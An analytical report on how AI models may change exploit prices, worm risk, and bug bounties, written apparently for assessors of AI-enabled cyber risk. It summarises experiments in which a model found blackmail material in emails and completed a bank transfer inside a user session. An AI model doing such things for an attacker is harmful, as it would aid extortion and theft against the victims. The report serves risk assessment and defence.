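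To put a dollar value on the scenario, Halstead and Righetti combined each attacker's ability with its willingness to release a worm and the damage a worm would do, which they put at $1 billion to $150 billion. Willingness matters because leading states can already make elite exploits but have reasons not to release worms, which can spread back to their own companies. The panel estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers of the kind in the scenario. A quarter of them would be 2,500 to 25,000 people, and only one has to be willing. That person would still have to build the rest of the worm, and Halstead and Righetti give someone at this level an 8% chance of doing so.

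They estimate that AI of this kind would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The top of the 90% range around each individual estimate is 10 to 100 times the bottom.

Halstead and Righetti also asked for direct forecasts, in case their own model was wrong.

| Forecast for 2026 | Without further AI progress | With AI that enables elite exploits |
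|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, median expert | about 12% | 41% |
| The same, median forecaster | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, median forecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion |

These answers all imply that AI would multiply the risk by roughly three to five, but they start from different baselines. Past worms suggest expected damage of about $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti reject the panel's baselines of $10 billion and $15 billion as implausible. Their evidence is therefore better for the multiplier than for the total, though the multiplier is based on answers from only about 20 people.

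The panel answered between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach the 25% bar in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look too late. They don't believe any publicly available model had reached the bar when they wrote, but they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would reach it.

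## Do market prices stay useful once AI produces exploits?

Suppose criminals charge $60,000 for a certain exploit in 2025. By 2027, they use AI models to write such exploits and charge $12,000. An assessor tests a new model, finds that it can write one for $5,000 and concludes that it saves an attacker only $7,000. But the $12,000 price already reflects sellers' use of AI. A price anchor is supposed to show what attackers can get without AI, so the comparison becomes circular once sellers use models.

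Some people who look for flaws already use AI. According to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), the startup Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in Apple's macOS in three weeks. Bynario reports its findings to Apple, but nobody has published how many brokers or criminal sellers use AI this way. An assessor therefore can't simply subtract AI's effect from today's prices.

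### A frozen baseline or an updated one

One fix is to freeze the baseline at a stated date, before models could do the work. Another is to update it every year and measure only what the newest model adds. The table extends the invented example to an attacker with $20,000. A capability still counts as new if the attacker can afford to get it using the model but not at the market price.

| Year | Market price | Cost with the newest model | Baseline frozen in 2025 | Baseline updated each year |
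|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $60,000 | $40,000 | not new | not new |
| 2026 | $30,000 | $15,000 | new | new |
| 2027 | $12,000 | $5,000 | new | not new |
| 2028 | $4,000 | $1,500 | new | not new |

Both verdicts for 2027 are correct. The attacker has the exploit because of AI, since it would have cost $60,000 in 2025. But withholding the 2027 model wouldn't stop this attacker, who could buy the exploit for $12,000. A developer deciding whether to release one model therefore needs the updated baseline, while a government assessing the effect of AI as a whole needs the frozen one.

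With the updated baseline, each developer can point out that its model adds little to what is already for sale, even though their models together have cut the price from $60,000 to $4,000. The choice of attacker also matters more, because the 2027 model adds something for an attacker with $8,000 but nothing for one with $20,000.

A baseline frozen at one year's prices goes out of date. An exploit for a 2025 phone may not work on a 2028 phone, so its price is a poor guide to the cost of attacking the newer one. Comparing a model with old prices also mixes AI's effect with other changes, including sanctions and better defences.

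If better defences push prices up, the results under the two baselines can swap. Suppose the market price doubles from $60,000 to $120,000, and a model can produce the exploit for $70,000. For an attacker with $100,000, the capability is new by the updated baseline but not by the frozen one, because $100,000 would have bought the exploit in 2025.

SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* lists Crowdfense's maximum prices for 2024, which were still current in early 2026. For phone exploits, an assessor would therefore reach the same verdict with either year's list, though what Crowdfense actually pays may have changed.

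Another option is to fix the amount of labour instead of the price. An assessor could record how many days skilled people need for a task without a model, as RAND did for exploit development, and multiply by current wages. This keeps sellers' use of AI out of the baseline, but it requires data from people working without models, who may become hard to find.

### Will cheaper flaws mean cheaper exploits?

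If models make flaws easier to find, more people can sell exploits, which should lower prices. A surplus has lowered prices before. *What Is a Bug Worth?* reports that Zerodium once cut its offer for a one-click iPhone exploit chain from $1.5 million to $1 million, citing oversupply.

But software makers can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Apple's iOS 26.6 update fixed almost 90 vulnerabilities, and MacRumors reports that Apple credited some of them to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex Security. Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in the database software SQLite that Google separately believed attackers were preparing to use. IT Brief New Zealand argues that a secret flaw stays useful for less time when AI makes others more likely to find it.

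When exploits stop working sooner, the price of each one can fall while access becomes more expensive. A buyer who pays $1.2 million for an exploit that lasts a year is paying $100,000 a month. If exploits last only four months, the same monthly rate gives a price of $400,000. Sellers who can't make one for that little will leave the market or charge more. At $600,000, an exploit costs half as much as before, but a year's access takes three of them and costs $1.8 million.

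How much AI shortens exploits' lives depends on how often people find the same flaw independently. RAND found a typical rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year for a private stockpile. *What Is a Bug Worth?* cites a 2017 study by Herr, Schneier and Morris that found a rate of 12.7% a year in public reports, mostly on browsers and Android. At a steady 12.7%, somebody would rediscover a flaw after about eight years on average. If AI raised the rate to 50%, it would take about two years. *What Is a Bug Worth?* argues that the rate is rising, but says no reliable public estimate exists for the most valuable exploits.

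The flaws that remain may also be harder to use. The same essay estimates that a modern exploit chain needs at least five components, compared with three about five years ago. If the cost per component fell from $300,000 to $200,000, the cost of the whole chain would still rise from $900,000 to $1 million. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* similarly argues that markets raise the price of whatever stays scarce. AISLE is a security vendor, so it has an interest in the claim that finding flaws remains valuable work.

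Several of these effects can happen at once, and a price alone can't show which is strongest.

| If AI mainly | Price of an exploit | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| lets more people find and sell exploits | falls | more sellers and more sales |
| shortens exploits' lives | falls | makers patch flaws sooner, and sellers offer shorter warranties |
| leaves only the harder flaws | rises | fewer sales and longer chains |
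| lets attackers earn more from each victim | rises | more sales, especially to criminals |

Counts of sales are much rarer than prices, but one can be worked out from figures published by Wordfence (2026), which pays for flaws in WordPress software. In April 2026 it paid $37,054 at an average of $205.86 per accepted report, so it accepted 180 reports. One month's figures can't show a trend, but if the average fell over the following year while the number of reports rose, that would favour the first explanation.

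### What a victim is worth

The last row of the table follows from a 2025 argument by Carlini and colleagues. Ransomware gangs treat most victims alike because studying each one takes too long. A model can read everything on a victim's computer and look for whatever that person would pay most to protect.

In one of their experiments, a model read the Enron emails mentioned earlier and correctly identified an employee who was having an affair, information a criminal could use for blackmail. In another, a model working inside a bank customer's web session filled in the forms for a $500 transfer. This cost about $3 in tokens, though the real bank would have asked for a second confirmation.

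Many of these attacks were still too expensive in 2025. Processing all the Enron emails for blackmail material would have cost several thousand dollars. Carlini and colleagues also spent $270 searching 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The search produced 54 suspected flaws, of which 19 were real and three were severe, so each severe flaw cost $90 in tokens. If a specialist had needed an hour to check each report at the $175 rate used earlier, the total cost per severe flaw would have been $3,240. The average bounty for a flaw of this type was $501, even at companies with millions of users, so Carlini and colleagues doubted that the attack was worthwhile. They expected cheaper models to change that.

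Their argument implies that criminals should be willing to pay more for an exploit. In the earlier example using Schechter and Smith's formula, an exploit was worth $200,000 to a thief who had an even chance of stealing $50,000 each time. If a model helps the thief extort $70,000 each time instead, the exploit is worth $300,000. But if defenders also use AI, and the chance that each theft exposes the exploit rises from 10% to 15%, its value falls back to $200,000. The price can therefore stay the same even when AI has greatly increased both the amount a thief can take and the risk of exposure.

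The increase should appear mostly on criminal forums. Brokers sell mostly to governments, and Carlini and colleagues expected 2025 models to add little for states, which already had the resources they needed.

### Broker prices since 2025

There is no public evidence that AI has changed what brokers pay for exploits. The broker Zerodium replaced its website with a single page in January 2025. ForkLog attributes the company's decline to competition from richer brokers such as Crowdfense and to faster updates from Apple and Google. AI is an unlikely cause because, a few months later, Carlini and colleagues still considered models worse than experts at finding and exploiting flaws.

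The $20 million offer that Advanced Security Solutions made in August 2025 doesn't show an effect of AI either. A new broker has a reason to advertise a sum that gets attention, whatever exploits cost to make.

Operation Zero would be a better test if anyone could establish what it was offering. One site reported that the firm had cut its phone offer to $2.5 million, but this is unconfirmed, and *What Is a Bug Worth?*, from the same site, says the firm kept its $20 million offer through 2025. That makes the cut seem even more doubtful, so it is poor evidence that AI made phone exploits cheaper.

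The US sanctions of February 2026 had a different cause, Peter Williams's sale of stolen tools. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes them as the first use of a US law against trade secret theft. The Treasury's announcement, which the forum user digicat reposted in *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*, mentions AI only once, where the Treasury accuses Operation Zero of trying to develop ways to extract personal data that people upload to AI applications.

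Sanctions and arrests could raise or lower prices. Researchers may demand more money to deal with a sanctioned broker, while its rivals may offer less because they face less competition. Neither sanctioned firm appears to have published new prices since February.

No broker seems to have published a new price list since April 2026, or said publicly how AI has affected its prices. Crowdfense has agreed to supply N-day exploits to NDAY Security, which tests companies' defences, but the announcement gives no prices. Forum prices stayed steady in 2026, according to the earlier BI.ZONE figures.

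Mark Dowd, whose former company sold exploits to governments, comes closest to giving a seller's view. In a 2026 interview paraphrased in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, he expected models to find zero-days most easily in products from less sophisticated makers, who are also slower to release patches. Makers such as Apple and Google can use AI to rebuild weak parts of their software. If he is right, exploits for obscure products should get cheaper while exploit chains for phones stay expensive.

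### Higher and lower bounties

Apple and Google have changed their bug bounties in roughly this pattern. Apple announced that rewards for iPhone exploits would rise from November 2025. Particle.news' *Apple Cuts macOS Bug Bounties, With TCC Bypass Rewards Down to $5,000* lists cuts to Mac rewards, including the one for bypassing the system that asks users for permission before an app can reach their files or camera. SecurityWeek reported the increases at Google.

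| Maximum reward for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain (Apple) | $1 million | $2 million |
| iPhone, one-click chain (Apple) | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Mac, full bypass of privacy controls (Apple) | about $30,500 | $5,000 |
| Pixel phone's security chip, zero-click with persistence (Google) | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| The same without persistence (Google) | $500,000 | $750,000 |

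Apple said it raised the payouts because better defences had made iPhone exploits harder to develop and because it wanted to stay ahead of commercial spyware. It didn't mention AI. It also said it would pay less for kinds of attack that are rare in the real world, which might explain the Mac cuts. But 9to5Mac called the cuts inexplicable when there was more Mac malware than ever.

Google's 2026 cut to its standard rewards for Chrome flaws is the clearest case of AI affecting what somebody pays for a flaw. Google explained that AI had made long reports effortless to write and that its own tools could now explain bugs and suggest fixes. TechRadar reports that Google reduced rewards for flaws that AI can find, while offering up to $250,000 for a full Chrome exploit chain.

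Google still expects to pay more in total in 2026 than it did in 2025, according to Fixed Intel. Lower rewards and a larger total would fit a growing supply of flaws, although the higher Android rewards could also raise the total. Lower bounties don't show that a criminal can get a Chrome exploit for less.

Comparing price changes across products could help separate their causes. Sanctions on a broker should affect its offers for many products at once. Hardening should raise the price of the hardened product, while AI that increases supply should lower prices most where models find flaws easily. Google's changes are consistent with both hardening and AI-increased supply, but market prices for the same products would be needed to show what attackers pay.

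### A flood of reports

Many bounty programmes are struggling with AI-written reports, but most of these reports aren't evidence that real flaws have become cheaper. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that the developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended their bounty in January 2026 because of fake and AI-generated submissions. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes a three-week period in March when submissions to the platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled, and most were false or low-quality. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for the same reason.

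False reports raise the cost of buying a real flaw even if the reward stays the same. For example, a programme might go from 100 reports, 30 of them real, to 400 reports, 40 of them real. If checking each report costs $175, the checking cost per real flaw triples from $583 to $1,750. The programme might then cut its rewards to save money, and an assessor could mistake the cut for a sign that flaws had become much easier to find.

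Reports of real flaws can also cause problems. HackerOne, another platform, paused its Internet Bug Bounty because AI had sped up reporting beyond what recipients could sort through and fix, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). If more people know about flaws that nobody has time to fix, attackers may get more use out of them, contrary to the prediction that AI will shorten exploits' lives.

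Apple now limits how many open reports each researcher can have, though researchers can ask for a higher limit. Apple may have contributed to the flood of reports by making a $1,000 payment for minor findings permanent the previous autumn. The limit at first kept Bynario from reporting an exploit that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Apple has since contacted the company and is reviewing its findings. A less patient researcher might have offered the exploit to a broker. If enough researchers did that, broker prices could fall without exploits becoming any cheaper to make.
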